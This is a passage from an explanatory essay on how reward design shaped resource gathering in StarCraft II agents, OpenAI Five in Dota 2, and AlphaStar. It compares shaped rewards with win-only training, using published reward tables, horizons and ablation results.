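Of the 2017 agents, only the best one with the spatial design learned to raise its income by producing workers and sending them to mine. The other two designs finished within five points of each other, as one would expect if both only kept the starting workers busy. Adding workers raised the total by about 19%, but only to 53% of the grandmaster's. The novice, who presumably understood that more workers meant more income, reached 91%.

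This is stronger evidence than the full game because the agents were rewarded only for resources, and most of them still didn't invest in getting more. An agent rewarded for a resource can learn to hold on to its existing supply well before it learns to expand it.

Zambaldi and colleagues improved the learner. Their agents trained for 10 billion steps, about 17 times as long as the earlier agents, and the best collected 5,055, an increase of more than a quarter. The reward was the same as before, so it can't explain the increase. The researchers attribute the gains across the mini-games to several changes, including a better learning algorithm, longer training, and settings chosen to help with exploration and credit assignment.

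Their BuildMarines results bear more directly on instrumental value. The relational agent scored 123, or 92% of the grandmaster's score, and it had to collect minerals to do so, even though it received no reward for collecting them. Agents can evidently learn to gather a resource because they can use it to produce something that is rewarded. This was easier to learn in the mini-game than it would be in a full match, since the mini-game allowed only the commands needed for producing marines. Vinyals and colleagues expected the task to be significantly harder without that restriction. The agent was also rewarded as soon as it produced each marine, without having to wait for a battle or victory. The final score counts only marines, so it doesn't show how many workers the agent built or whether it gathered more minerals than it needed.

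### Where the score and winning come apart

Testing whether a reward for wealth gets in the way of winning requires agents that can win. Pang, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained such agents in *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* by making the game much easier to learn. They searched expert players' recorded matches for common sequences of commands, such as selecting a worker and ordering a building, and let the agent use each sequence as one action. Every eight seconds, a controller chose between a network that ran the base and a policy that ran the army. The agents played Protoss on a small map, with only two types of soldier and no second base, and trained against easy opponents before harder ones.

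The built-in opponents have ten levels of difficulty, and the top three cheat, for instance by receiving extra resources. After training against opponents up to level 7, Pang and colleagues' best agent won 93 of 100 games at that level.

Pang and colleagues compared three rewards: the win-only reward, the Blizzard score and one of their own design. At level 2, the win rate didn't always rise with the Blizzard score. An agent trying to raise its score could pass up an attack on the enemy base and miss its best opportunity to win. Here the reward probably did distort play, since the opponent was weak enough to beat and the agent had the means to beat it. The mismatch appeared especially at low difficulty, which makes sense because a weak opponent is less likely than a strong one to punish an agent for accumulating resources without building an army.

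The handcrafted reward depended on the result of the game, with a penalty for taking longer, and included smaller rewards based on the numbers of workers, buildings and soldiers. The penalty works against the incentive to delay that the Blizzard score creates. Agents trained on the win-only reward did about as well on easy levels as those trained on the handcrafted one, but the win-only agents did noticeably worse at level 7. Pang and colleagues say that harder opponents give an agent less positive feedback, which would leave a win-only agent with little to learn from.

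The agents that won on easy levels with the win-only reward needed minerals to build soldiers, so they must have kept some kind of economy going without a reward for it. The command sequences helped, since the most common one sent a worker to gather. An agent that used a simple rule for attacking produced workers until it had nearly enough, then produced soldiers, and then attacked. Pang and colleagues say the agent learned this order by itself, but their preferred reward gave credit for workers as well as for winning. Worker counts from the win-only runs could have shown how much of that early growth the extra reward caused, but the published comparison covered win rates.

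## OpenAI Five: gold, experience and kills in Dota 2

OpenAI trained OpenAI Five to play the team game Dota 2, and in April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG. Its agents received a reward for every unit of gold they gained. They played far better than the StarCraft agents of 2017 and 2018. OpenAI published the full list of rewards, so readers can compare what the agents did with the reward for each event. OpenAI also trained agents that were rewarded only for winning, first in a one-against-one version of the game and later with full teams.

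### How the game works

Dota 2, which Valve released in 2013, is a game for two teams of five. Each player controls one character, called a hero. The teams defend bases in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the enemy's base. Three paths called lanes, lined with defensive towers, connect the bases. Small soldiers called creeps, which no player controls, march down the lanes and attack any enemy they meet.

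Heroes gain gold and experience mainly by killing things. To earn a creep's gold, a hero has to time its attack to land the killing blow, called the last hit. A hero can also deny a creep on its own side by killing it. According to Kollortz's student report on OpenAI Five, this stops the enemy hero from getting the creep's gold and some of its experience. There are more creeps in camps away from the lanes. Steadily collecting gold from creeps is called farming. Killing enemy heroes and destroying towers also earns gold, and every hero receives a small income automatically.

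Gold buys items that make a hero stronger, and experience improves its abilities. As with minerals in StarCraft, a player who ignores gold will usually lose. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each of OpenAI's agents chose roughly 20,000 actions in that time.

OpenAI Five used five copies of one neural network, each controlling one hero. It learned by self-play, with 80% of its games against the latest version of itself and 20% against older ones. OpenAI (2019) reports that it had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota by the time it faced OG. It was never trained to imitate human games, so it didn't learn to farm by copying people.

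OpenAI's team chose the rewards based on its own familiarity with the game, and hand-written scripts decided which items each hero bought and in what order. Because those scripts turned gold into strength almost automatically, the agents only had to learn that having more gold led to something good, not what gold was for. One exception was buyback, which means spending gold to revive a dead hero at once. OpenAI handed that decision to the agents in December 2018.

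### What each event paid

When OpenAI first showed a one-against-one Dota bot in August 2017, Irpan guessed in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* (2017) that the bot was rewarded for more than winning. Irpan wrote that a reward for winning alone "would be insane", though perhaps barely possible. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *More on Dota 2* (2017) that the bot was rewarded for health and last hits as well as for winning.

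The list of rewards for the five-hero system is much longer. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) gives about twenty, and the table shows the most relevant ones. The last column shows how much gold would give a hero the same reward at the start of a game.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it | Same reward in gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team | 833 |
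| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero that gains it | 1 |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | The hero that gains it | 0.33 |
| Getting a last hit | −0.16 | The hero that gets it | −27 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The killer | −100 |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that dies | −167 |
| Denying a creep | 0.15 | The hero that denies it | 25 |
| Destroying an outer tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team | 375 |
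| Destroying a barracks in the enemy base | 6 | Every hero on the team | 1,000 |

A hero gets as much reward for gaining 833 gold as for winning, and 833 gold is a small part of what a hero gains in 45 minutes. Gold counts for less relative to winning when the rewards are added up across the team, because a win earns all five heroes 5 each, or 25 in total, while 1,000 gold earns 6 for one hero.

OpenAI Five's reward includes small deductions for last hits and kills, meant to offset part of the reward for the gold and experience they bring, not to discourage either. Berner and colleagues put the total reward for a last hit at about 0.4 after the deduction, which means that the gold and experience from a typical creep add about 0.56. Hero kills work the same way. If a kill brings 250 gold and 150 experience, the agent receives 1.5 for the gold and 0.3 for the experience, minus 0.6 for the kill,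 for a total of 1.2. Most kills had a positive total reward.

All of these amounts shrink as the game goes on, except the reward for winning. Heroes grow so strong that they collect gold and kills much faster late in a game, and the designers worried that the agents would learn mainly from the later stages. They multiplied every other reward by

0.6^(T/10)

where T is the number of minutes since the start. The factor is 1 at the beginning, 0.6 after ten minutes and 0.216 after thirty. A hero that gains 1,000 gold at the start gets 6, and one that gains it at minute 30 gets about 1.3. Matching the 5 for a win then takes nearly 3,900 gold. Whatever pull the gold reward had on the agents was therefore strongest in the opening, when gathering is also most useful for winning later.

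The design seems to have spread. *Honor of Kings Arena* (2022), which lets researchers train agents on another game of the same type, uses the same values as OpenAI Five: 0.006 for a unit of gold, −0.6 for killing a hero and −1 for dying. Its rewards for a hero's health and magical energy also match, so the values were probably borrowed. *Hokoff* (2024), a dataset from that game, still includes farming in the reward.

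### Sharing with teammates and subtracting the enemy's rewards

Most rewards in the table go to a single hero, which raises the question of how much its teammates should care. OpenAI settled this with a number called team spirit, written τ (tau). If a hero earns ρ and the average for its team is ρ̄, the hero receives

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

At a team spirit of 0, each hero keeps what it earns. At 1, all five split everything equally.

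Suppose one hero gains 1,000 gold at the start of a game, which earns a reward of 6, and its teammates gain nothing. The team average is 6/5 = 1.2. With τ = 0.3, that hero receives 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 4.56, and each teammate receives 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36. The five rewards still add up to 6. With τ = 1, every hero receives 1.2.

OpenAI raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1 over the main training run. It ultimately wanted teamwork, but when a hero shares all its teammates' rewards, it is harder to tell which rewards came from its own actions. In small experiments, agents with no team spirit learned fastest at the very beginning, but agents with a value of 0.5 soon overtook them. Berner and colleagues expected full sharing to be best later in training, though they didn't test that.

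OpenAI then subtracted the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's own reward. If one enemy gains 1,000 gold at the start of the game, every hero on the other side loses 1.2 in reward. If an enemy dies, its penalty of −1 becomes a gain of 0.2 for each opponent. According to OpenAI (2018), the subtraction is meant to stop the agents from finding situations that benefit both teams. Two teams could otherwise both do well by farming for an hour without fighting, but the subtraction leaves them with no net reward if they farm at the same rate.

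The gold reward depends on how rich a hero's team becomes relative to the enemy, so making the enemy poorer works just as well as farming. This ties the reward more closely to winning than the Blizzard score in StarCraft II, which counted only a player's own wealth.

### Why the payments do not cancel

Berner and colleagues write that they modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but that the method's guarantees do not apply. They don't explain why, though some of the reasons are clear from the details of the reward.

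Most importantly, a hero keeps the reward for gold even after it spends or loses the gold. Suppose a hero gains 500 gold, loses it by dying, and gains 500 again. Leaving aside the penalty for dying, it has collected a reward of 6 and holds 500 gold. A reward based on the gold it holds would have given 3, taken 3 away, and then given 3 again. Using all the gold a hero has ever gained as the score, a total that never falls, would not restore the guarantee. The score would still have to drop to zero when the game ends, and OpenAI took no reward back at that point.

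The rewards for health come much closer to cancelling out. Agents lost reward when a hero's health fell and gained it when the hero healed. With constant weights, a hero that fell from full to half health would lose about 0.56 and get 0.56 back when it healed. Because the weights shrink during the game, a hero that is hurt at minute 10 and has recovered by minute 11 loses 0.34 and gets back 0.32.

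Since the rewards for gold don't cancel, they could in principle have taught the agents to put off winning. The subtraction doesn't rule this out, because a team that earns gold faster than its opponents still gains reward with every extra minute. Suppose a team could end the game at minute 30 but would gain 1,000 more gold than the enemy by waiting a minute. With full sharing, waiting adds 1,000 × 0.006 × 0.216 / 5, or about 0.26, to each hero's reward. With the discounting OpenAI used at the end of training, the delay reduces the value of the win by about 0.34. Finishing is therefore slightly better, but a somewhat larger lead in income would make waiting the better choice.

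OpenAI Five showed no sign of dawdling in this way. Berner and colleagues describe it as pressing hard whenever it held a significant advantage, and it beat OG in games of 38 and 21 minutes. They did find one case where the shaped reward failed to track winning. While tracing a fault, a team member set 128 of the network's numbers to zero. The altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original, but its shaped reward was about the same. Berner and colleagues think this is why training had never found the improvement.

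### How far ahead the agents looked

The reward of 5 for winning also counted for less the further away the win was. Berner and colleagues describe discounting by its horizon, H = 0.133/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and 0.133 is the length of a step in seconds. A reward one horizon away counts for about 37% of its full amount, and a reward two horizons away for about 14%.

Many of OpenAI's smaller experiments used a horizon of 180 seconds. In those runs, a win ten minutes away was worth 0.18 to a hero, the same as gaining 30 gold immediately early in the game. A win 45 minutes away was worth less than two millionths. So for most of a game, these agents learned almost entirely from gold, experience, fights and buildings, and the result could influence their learning only near the end.

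In the main run, OpenAI lengthened the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds. With the longer horizon, a win ten minutes away is worth about 2.4 and one 45 minutes away about 0.2. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) says this setting was meant to favour destroying towers and winning over farming and kills. The incentive to collect gold, relative to winning, therefore changed a good deal during training even though the reward for gold stayed at 0.006.

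### What the agents did with these incentives

Early in training, OpenAI Five tended to take big group fights rather than save up resources. It won in under 20 minutes if the fights went well. If the enemy avoided them, it fell far behind with no way to recover, and often took more than 45 minutes to lose.

The agents received a reward for every unit of gold, but they were also rewarded for kills, and that reward came immediately. Berner and colleagues say that the heroes' habit of staying together in one lane brought them more reward in the short term and less in the long term, because they gave up the resources in the other two lanes. Staying together therefore makes sense for agents with a short horizon.

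OpenAI tried to spread the heroes out by assigning them to lanes and, until a random point in the game, subtracting 0.15 from a hero's reward for every second it spent elsewhere. This penalty came to 9 a minute, equal to the reward for 1,500 gold at the start of the game. It strongly encouraged heroes to collect the resources in every lane, but agents that OpenAI later trained without it improved about as fast.

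As the agents got better, they learned to avoid fights when they were behind and gather resources instead. One would expect this of an agent that gathered gold in order to win, but the rewards also favour it. A weak team that picks a fight loses heroes, with a penalty of 1 for each, and its opponents collect gold for killing them.

OpenAI Five also began to concentrate resources on its strongest heroes, as human teams do. The reward for gold explains this less well. Once team spirit reaches 1, that reward is the same whichever hero gets the gold, so the agents had no direct reason to prefer one hero. The strongest heroes presumably got the gold because they could do more with it, though that would have included collecting more gold.

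OpenAI reports that the version that beat amateur teams in June 2018 gave a lot of early gold and experience to support heroes, which usually get little of either in human teams. According to OpenAI, this let the team do its greatest damage sooner and win fights early. Low team spirit could have had a similar effect, since each hero would then be rewarded mainly for its own gold, but OpenAI didn't test that.

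The 2018 version wasn't especially good at farming either. The professional commentator Blitz judged its last-hitting to be about average for a Dota player. It gave up gold from farming to group its heroes and attack towers, which OpenAI took as evidence of long-term planning. This priority matches professional play, but the agents weren't giving up reward to win. Under the published weights, destroying an outer tower earns each of the five heroes a reward of 2.25. The total of 11.25 equals the reward for gaining 1,875 gold, so an agent maximizing only its shaped reward would attack towers too.

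In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost two games to professional players at The International, Dota's main tournament. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* (2018) noted that it kept up with the humans on kills but very rarely on gold. OpenAI Five was rewarded for every unit of gold, yet it gathered less than the human players, who had no such reward but understood what gold was for. This is weak evidence about the agents' priorities, because losing teams tend to fall behind on gold anyway.

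The agents sometimes learned useful skills that had no reward of their own. One is creep blocking, where a hero walks in front of its own creeps to slow them down, so that the two sides meet closer to its own tower. OpenAI had trained its one-against-one bot in this skill separately, with a special reward. A team member then left a two-against-two agent training while on vacation and returned to find it had learned to block creeps without that reward. The agent presumably still had its other rewards, and a hero can farm more safely near its own tower, so it may have learned to block because doing so helped it collect gold, win or both.

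In an April 2019 online question-and-answer session run by an OpenAI developer with the username nadipity, another developer gave a similar example. The agents learned to move heroes around the map early in the game, which the team had expected to be very hard because it means losing reward at first. A hero walking to another lane isn't killing creeps, though it may collect kills and towers when it gets there.

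Berner and colleagues say that OpenAI Five used up resources more readily than human players, who tend to save them in case a better opportunity comes. A script kept buying wards, items that let a team see part of the map, and the agents sometimes threw them away by dropping several on the same spot. The developers theorized that the agents were clearing space for more valuable items. This doesn't show whether the agents would have saved gold, because scripts did nearly all of the spending.

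Some of OpenAI Five's style came from the rules rather than the reward. In its early matches, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that delivers items. A normal game gives each team a single courier that can die. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) attributes OpenAI Five's trademark constant attacks to the extra couriers, because heroes kept receiving healing items and didn't need to return to base.

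Mistakes in the reward didn't always ruin the agents' play. The version that beat good amateur teams had trained with a bug that heavily penalized heroes for reaching level 25, the opposite of what the designers intended. Fixing that and several other bugs made training faster. Heroes reach level 25 late in a game, if at all, so the penalty probably affected only a small part of the agents' training.

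To look for evidence of planning, Raiman and colleagues trained small additional networks to read OpenAI Five's internal state and predict future events, including which buildings a hero would attack, how much gold it would gain and how its wealth would rank within the team. They found signs of plans to attack particular buildings 30 to 90 seconds ahead, but gave no accuracy figures for gold. Even accurate predictions of gold would do little to show whether the agent pursued gold as a reward or as a means of winning, because it would need to anticipate gold both to estimate its return from a gold reward and to use gold to win.

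Berner and colleagues say that the shaped reward probably influenced how OpenAI Five played. The agents' behaviour is consistent with that, but most of it would have made sense whether they were rewarded for gold or for winning. Separating the two explanations requires agents trained without the extra rewards.

### One against one, with a reward only for winning

OpenAI first used the one-against-one game to train an agent that was rewarded only for the result. This game is much shorter, and a player can win it by destroying a tower or killing the opponent twice. The usual bot was rewarded for last hits and kills, among other things.

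A win-only reward, which Irpan had called insane ten months earlier, worked fairly well. The bot took about ten times as long to train, and its progress stalled for a while in the middle, but it reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, which OpenAI describes as the level of a semi-professional. The best bot with the shaped reward reached 90.

The win-only bot probably had to farm to get that far, since last hits are the main source of gold in a one-against-one game. A count of its last hits would show how much it farmed, but OpenAI did not publish one. The 2017 bot with the shaped reward got about 97 last hits in ten minutes, out of a possible 101, and a scripted bot got 70 with no opponent in the lane. If the win-only bot had got 90, the reward for last hits would explain very little of the farming, and if it had got 50, the reward would explain a lot.

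Participants in a forum discussion disagreed about what the result meant for the full game. gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, thought it suggested that the extra rewards weren't contributing much. Another participant suspected that training would be intractable without them. In April 2019, nadipity said that OpenAI still hadn't tried a win-only reward with full teams.

### Five against five, with a reward only for winning

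When OpenAI did try it, in a small experiment, the agents learned to play. Berner and colleagues call this surprising. The win-only agents reached a TrueSkill of 155 on a scale where random play is 0 and a gap of 8.3 means that the stronger side wins about 80% of games. A scripted bot that could defeat beginners but not amateurs had a rating of about 105, and the win-only agents beat it consistently. They needed far more games to get there than agents with the shaped reward. (The ratings come from a different set of opponents from those in the one-against-one experiment, so 155 and 70 can't be compared.)

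Unlike the 2017 StarCraft II agents that were rewarded only for winning, these agents had wins to learn from because they trained by self-play. When an agent plays a copy of itself, one side wins nearly every game, however badly both play. Dota's creeps probably help too, because they march on the enemy base whatever the heroes do, which pushes even an aimless game towards a result.

Other features of OpenAI's training may have made it easier for the agents to discover the value of gold. Scripts bought the items, and OpenAI varied heroes' starting gold slightly from game to game. If heroes with more gold won more often, the agents could learn that gold was useful before they learned how to earn it.

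The version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions had a rating of 254, 99 points above the agent trained without the extra rewards. That gap does not measure the effect of the rewards, because the champion version had also trained for ten months on a huge number of machines. A fairer comparison is with the agents that OpenAI trained with the extra rewards at the same small scale. The published description of that comparison reports a large loss in efficiency when the extra rewards were removed.

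Even that comparison is flawed, because the runs differed in horizon as well as reward. The win-only agents had a horizon of one hour, compared with 180 seconds for the shaped agents. OpenAI had good reason to use the longer horizon, because at 180 seconds a win-only agent would have learned almost nothing from the first half of a game. With a one-hour horizon, a win 45 minutes away still counts for about 47% of its full value.

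The longer horizon could have helped or hurt. An already skilled agent played better when OpenAI trained it further with horizons of up to 6 to 12 minutes, but Berner and colleagues did not expect long-range planning from agents starting from scratch. With a one-hour horizon, every action shares credit for everything that happens over the next hour, most of which it did not affect. Some of the slow learning may therefore come from the long horizon rather than the missing rewards. A run with the shaped reward and a one-hour horizon would have separated the two effects, but Berner and colleagues don't report one.

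They also give no figures for gold, last hits or experience in the win-only games. They report only an impression from watching that the agents were less effective at the beginning of the game but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end.

A plausible explanation for the weak start is that the extra rewards taught agents to farm early and well, while gold's value for winning was enough to teach only a cruder kind of farming. Farming matters most at the beginning, when a win-only agent has the least to learn from. If a hero kills a creep in minute 3 and its team wins in minute 45, the hero takes nearly 19,000 more actions before the win. With the shaped reward, it gets 0.006 per unit of gold immediately.

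The agents' success late in the game is harder to interpret. They weren't rewarded for getting gold, yet they must have had a fair amount, because they beat a scripted opponent that was also buying items. Heroes in Dota receive some gold for doing nothing and more for winning fights, so an agent could become quite rich by learning to fight, without learning to farm.

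## AlphaStar: paid to resemble human build orders

In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league of StarCraft II, two years after the company's first agents had failed to beat the easiest built-in opponent. It got no reward for the size of its economy, which counts toward the Blizzard score, or for gaining resources, as OpenAI Five did for gold. Besides the reward for winning, some of its agents got a reward for building what a particular human player had built. Unlike OpenAI Five, AlphaStar also started by copying people, so it could have learned to gather resources from them and not only from reward.

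### Copying human games

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes two stages of training. In the first, a neural network learned to predict a human player's next action from 971,000 replays (recordings of games) by players in the top 22%. At each step, the network received roughly what the player could see and gave probabilities for what to do next, with which units, and where. Training moved those probabilities towards the human's choice. DeepMind finished this stage by training the network on 16,000 games that very strong players had won.

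This stage involves no reward. The network learns to send workers to the minerals, train more workers and build new bases because people do those things in the replays. After this stage, it won 96% of its Protoss games against the "elite" built-in opponent and rated above 84% of human players on Battle.net, the online service where people play ranked matches. It could hardly have done that without a working economy, so AlphaStar was already gathering resources before it received its first reward.

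The instrumental value of minerals still helps explain why the agent gathers them, but through people's experience and not the agent's. If the agent gathers more than the people it copied after the second stage, which trains it to win, imitation alone doesn't explain the difference.

### A reward for winning and a penalty for drifting

In the second stage, agents played each other and trained by reinforcement learning. They received a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. DeepMind used no discount, so a win after half an hour counted as much as a win after five minutes. As in the mining game at γ = 1, agents had no reason to hurry or delay a win. An agent could build a larger economy than it needed without reducing its reward, provided that it still won.

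The agents formed a league. Three main agents, one for each race, trained against themselves and against frozen copies of earlier agents. Nine others, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. After 44 days the league had produced almost 900 players.

Throughout this stage, the agents also received a penalty when their action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation policy. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If p(a) is the imitation policy's probability for an action and q(a) is the agent's, the divergence measured from the imitation policy is

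D = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a))

where the sum runs over all the possible actions. Suppose that the choice is between a worker and a soldier, and the imitation policy picks the worker 60% of the time. An agent that picks it 50% of the time has a divergence of about 0.02. For an agent that picks it only 10% of the time, the figure is about 0.75. Small departures are cheap and large ones expensive.

The penalty for moving away from the imitation policy covers every decision in the game, including whether to train one more worker. An agent is penalised both for stopping worker training when people would continue and for continuing when people would stop. The penalty therefore helps to preserve a human level of gathering without favouring more of it.

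### How a build order becomes a reward

AlphaStar also received pseudo-rewards for following human strategies. For each game, DeepMind could pick a human replay at random and extract a summary of its strategy, called z. One part of z is the build order, which Vinyals and colleagues define as the first 20 buildings and units the player constructed. The other part records which units, buildings, effects and upgrades were present during the game. The agent received z as an input that specified which strategy to follow.

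DeepMind compared build orders using the edit distance, the smallest number of items that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one list into another. Suppose a human Protoss player builds a pylon (which allows more units), a gateway (which trains soldiers), an assimilator (which collects gas) and a nexus (a new base), in that order.

| Agent's build order | Difference from the human's | Edit distance |
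|---|---|---|
| Pylon, gateway, assimilator, nexus | None | 0 |
| Pylon, gateway, assimilator, assimilator, nexus | One extra gas building | 1 |
| Pylon, gateway, assimilator, nexus, nexus | One extra base | 1 |
| Pylon, gateway, assimilator | One base missing | 1 |
| Pylon, gateway, gateway, nexus | Second gateway in place of the gas building | 1 |
| Pylon, gateway, assimilator, nexus, nexus, nexus | Two extra bases | 2 |

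If the reward falls by the same amount for every edit, an extra base lowers it as much as a missing one, and a second extra base lowers it by that amount again. Under the Blizzard score, the resources spent on each extra base would still have counted in full toward the agent's total. The build-order reward is highest when the agent matches the human, whether the human was greedy or frugal.

For the second part of z, DeepMind used the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two lists of equal length differ. Suppose a human's game included stalkers, a type of soldier, but no aircraft. If the agent builds both, the lists differ in one position. Building fifty aircraft counts the same as building one, because the entry only records whether the type appeared.

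Later papers differ on whether the second part of z counts units or only lists which ones appeared. *Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021), a critique based on a small-scale reproduction, calls it "unit counts". *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), which presents a similar agent built at the Chinese company Tencent, describes a list of which units appeared, as Vinyals and colleagues do. The Tencent team compared the lists by Manhattan distance, which adds up the sizes of the differences and equals Hamming distance when every entry is a yes or a no. Even if the entries were counts, the agent would do best by matching the human's numbers, so neither reading rewards it for having as many units as possible.

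Workers are a harder case, because "buildings and units" could include them. A player starts with a dozen and usually trains more straight away, so if workers count, they would take up much of a list of only 20 items. The reward would then encourage an agent to train about as many workers as the human did in the opening minutes, but it would have no direct effect on worker numbers later. If they don't count, the build-order reward has no direct effect on worker numbers at any stage. Players and researchers often leave workers out of build orders. A sample build order in *TacticCraft* (2025), from a project on steering StarCraft agents, covers nearly three minutes of a game and lists no workers, though the player must have been training them. This is only weak evidence about AlphaStar's list. The record of which types appeared doesn't affect worker numbers, since every player starts with workers.

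According to Liu, the agent received a negative reward at each step equal to the difference between its game and the human's. Unlike potential-based shaping, this penalty doesn't cancel out, so it could draw an agent away from the best way to win and towards the sampled human's way. This was partly intended, because Vinyals and colleagues wanted the main agents to keep practising many human strategies, so that they didn't settle on one and forget how to play the rest. Liu objects that the reward encourages agents to imitate humans rather than discover new tactics.

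Several features of the training limited the effect of these rewards. Only the main agents received them, and each type was active with a probability of 25%. If there were two types and they switched on independently, neither would have been active in about 56% of cases. The agents also trained without any z, which left them free to choose a strategy. DeepMind tested them in this mode on Battle.net, where AlphaStar rated above 99.8% of ranked players. The agent had no human build order to follow in those games, so the pseudo-rewards could have affected its play only through habits formed in training.

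Liu reviewed 90 AlphaStar replays and found its openings repetitive. In about 93% of its games as the Zerg, it first built a second base and then produced ravagers, a type of soldier, to attack. Imitation is enough to explain the early second base, without any preference for resources, since the human Zerg player in the *TacticCraft* sample built one 48 seconds into the game. Liu also describes games where AlphaStar lost its second base early and tried to build another far away, where the enemy could easily attack its workers. AlphaStar may have done this for the income, or it may have been repeating a human opening in a situation where it no longer made sense.

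### What the human data was worth

Vinyals and colleagues tested the uses of human data by starting with none of them and adding them back. The table gives the resulting Elo ratings, which estimate playing strength from match results, and those of some simple opponents. A bot that never acts is rated zero.

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| Bot that never acts | 0 |
| Agent trained with no human data | 149 |
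| Built-in "very easy" opponent | 418 |
| Built-in "elite" opponent | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from an imitation start | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the drift penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, plus z | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human data was better than a bot that does nothing and much worse than an opponent that beginners can beat. An agent trained only to copy people, without any reward, was far stronger than one trained only by reinforcement learning.

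For an agent that had started from imitation, reinforcement learning added only 84 points, and the drift penalty added another 380. DeepMind's second post about the system, *AlphaStar* (October 2019), explains why such a penalty helps. Some strategies are easier to improve than others, and without the penalty an agent concentrates on the easier ones. The strategies it neglects then seem less and less effective, even if they would have been good with more practice.

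Adding z brought the last 140 points of the increase from 149 to 1,540, about a tenth of the total. This step both gave the agent a human strategy as an input and rewarded it for following that strategy, so the 140 points don't measure the effect of the pseudo-rewards alone. Testing a version with the input but no reward would separate the two effects. The pseudo-rewards contributed much less to playing strength than the imitation that came before them.

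None of these ratings measures resource gathering. The agent with no human data may have failed to mine, or it may have mined steadily but never learned to attack, like most of the score-trained agents of 2017. Its result is weak evidence either way, as are the results of the lava agents that never found the opening.

The tests were also limited to one map, one race and 10 billion steps. Vinyals and colleagues report that the full system processed about 50,000 steps a second for each agent. At that speed, 10 billion steps take a little over two days, compared with 44 days of training for the final agents. An agent with no human data might have got further with more time.

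The result still contrasts with that of OpenAI's Dota agents, which learned to play from scratch when rewarded only for winning. Differences between the games probably explain some of this. StarCraft has no creeps to push a match towards a result, so two aimless players can easily draw by failing to destroy each other's buildings, and a draw gives both a reward of 0. AlphaStar also had no scripts to spend its minerals. To get soldiers, it had to choose the right building, give the right order and have already built whatever the order required.

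Choi (2020), a member of the team, explains in the master's thesis *AlphaStar* why self-play alone would almost never discover useful strategies. The example is the Banshee, an aircraft that can turn invisible. To use it well, a player has to scout the enemy's defences, put up a series of buildings, produce the Banshee, research invisibility, and then strike and retreat at the right moments. A player who gets any of these steps wrong is worse off than one who never tried, so nothing leads an agent exploring at random from one step to the next.

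The argument applies less well to gathering. Each additional worker brings in a little more income, so an agent can improve its economy gradually. But an agent rewarded only for winning must know how to turn income into wins before it can learn that income is good, and that takes the kind of long sequence that Choi describes. The failure of the agent with no human data is therefore better evidence that StarCraft is hard to explore than that minerals lack instrumental value for such an agent.

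### The surplus workers

AlphaStar's best-known case of apparent hoarding comes from an earlier version, which kept training workers past the point where most strong players stop. Viewers could see this in January 2019, when DeepMind broadcast matches the agent had played the previous month against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. AlphaStar won all ten games, five against each player.

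Irpan, who had guessed at the rewards behind OpenAI's first Dota bot, wrote that one of AlphaStar's main habits was to keep building workers until its base could use no more, even when that delayed its second base. Human players had tried this before, but they often stop earlier because each new worker adds less income than the last.

The extra workers still brought in some minerals, and AlphaStar spent minerals to build them, so it wasn't hoarding in the ordinary sense of letting minerals pile up. It differed from human players in how much it invested in its first base before starting a second.

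Irpan explains the extra workers as insurance. Players often send fast units to kill enemy workers, and a player with spare ones can absorb the loss. Suppose that a base has full-time work for 16 workers and a raid kills six. A player who had 16 loses more than a third of their income until they can train replacements, while a player who had 22 still has 16. The six spare workers cost 300 minerals at 50 each, which looks expensive unless a raid comes. They can also move to the second base as soon as it is ready, which makes up for part of the delay.

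This would make the surplus instrumentally valuable, and the history of the league offers some support. According to DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), early agents favoured risky surprise attacks. As training went on, agents abandoned these for other strategies, such as "over-extending a base with more workers" and sacrificing two Oracles, a type of aircraft, to disrupt the opponent's workers. Spare workers are worth more in a league where opponents raid workers.

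The surplus could also be a by-product of self-play. AlphaStar's agents learned to beat one another, and a habit that helps or does no harm against other agents may work badly against people. But self-play doesn't always push agents towards larger economies. Han and colleagues ran a scaled-down copy of AlphaStar's league, with agents that also began by imitating people. In several repetitions, their main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, which require a small economy and a quick army. They suspected that it had explored too little. AlphaStar's league had also gone through a phase of early attacks, so the smaller league may never have got past it. In both cases, how much the agents invested depended on which opponents they had to beat.

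AlphaStar's fine control may also explain why it built so many workers. It averaged about 280 actions a minute in these matches, fewer than the professionals, but Irpan reports that viewers saw bursts of 900 or even 1,500, far beyond any human. An agent that can win fights with fewer soldiers can spend more on workers. Fine control may also have made the workers useful in defense. Liu describes a replay of the later version in which AlphaStar used its workers to fight off attacking soldiers, pulling each injured worker back in time and losing none. Liu thinks a sensible human would have retreated. If AlphaStar could defend itself with workers, building many of them was less risky for it than for a person.

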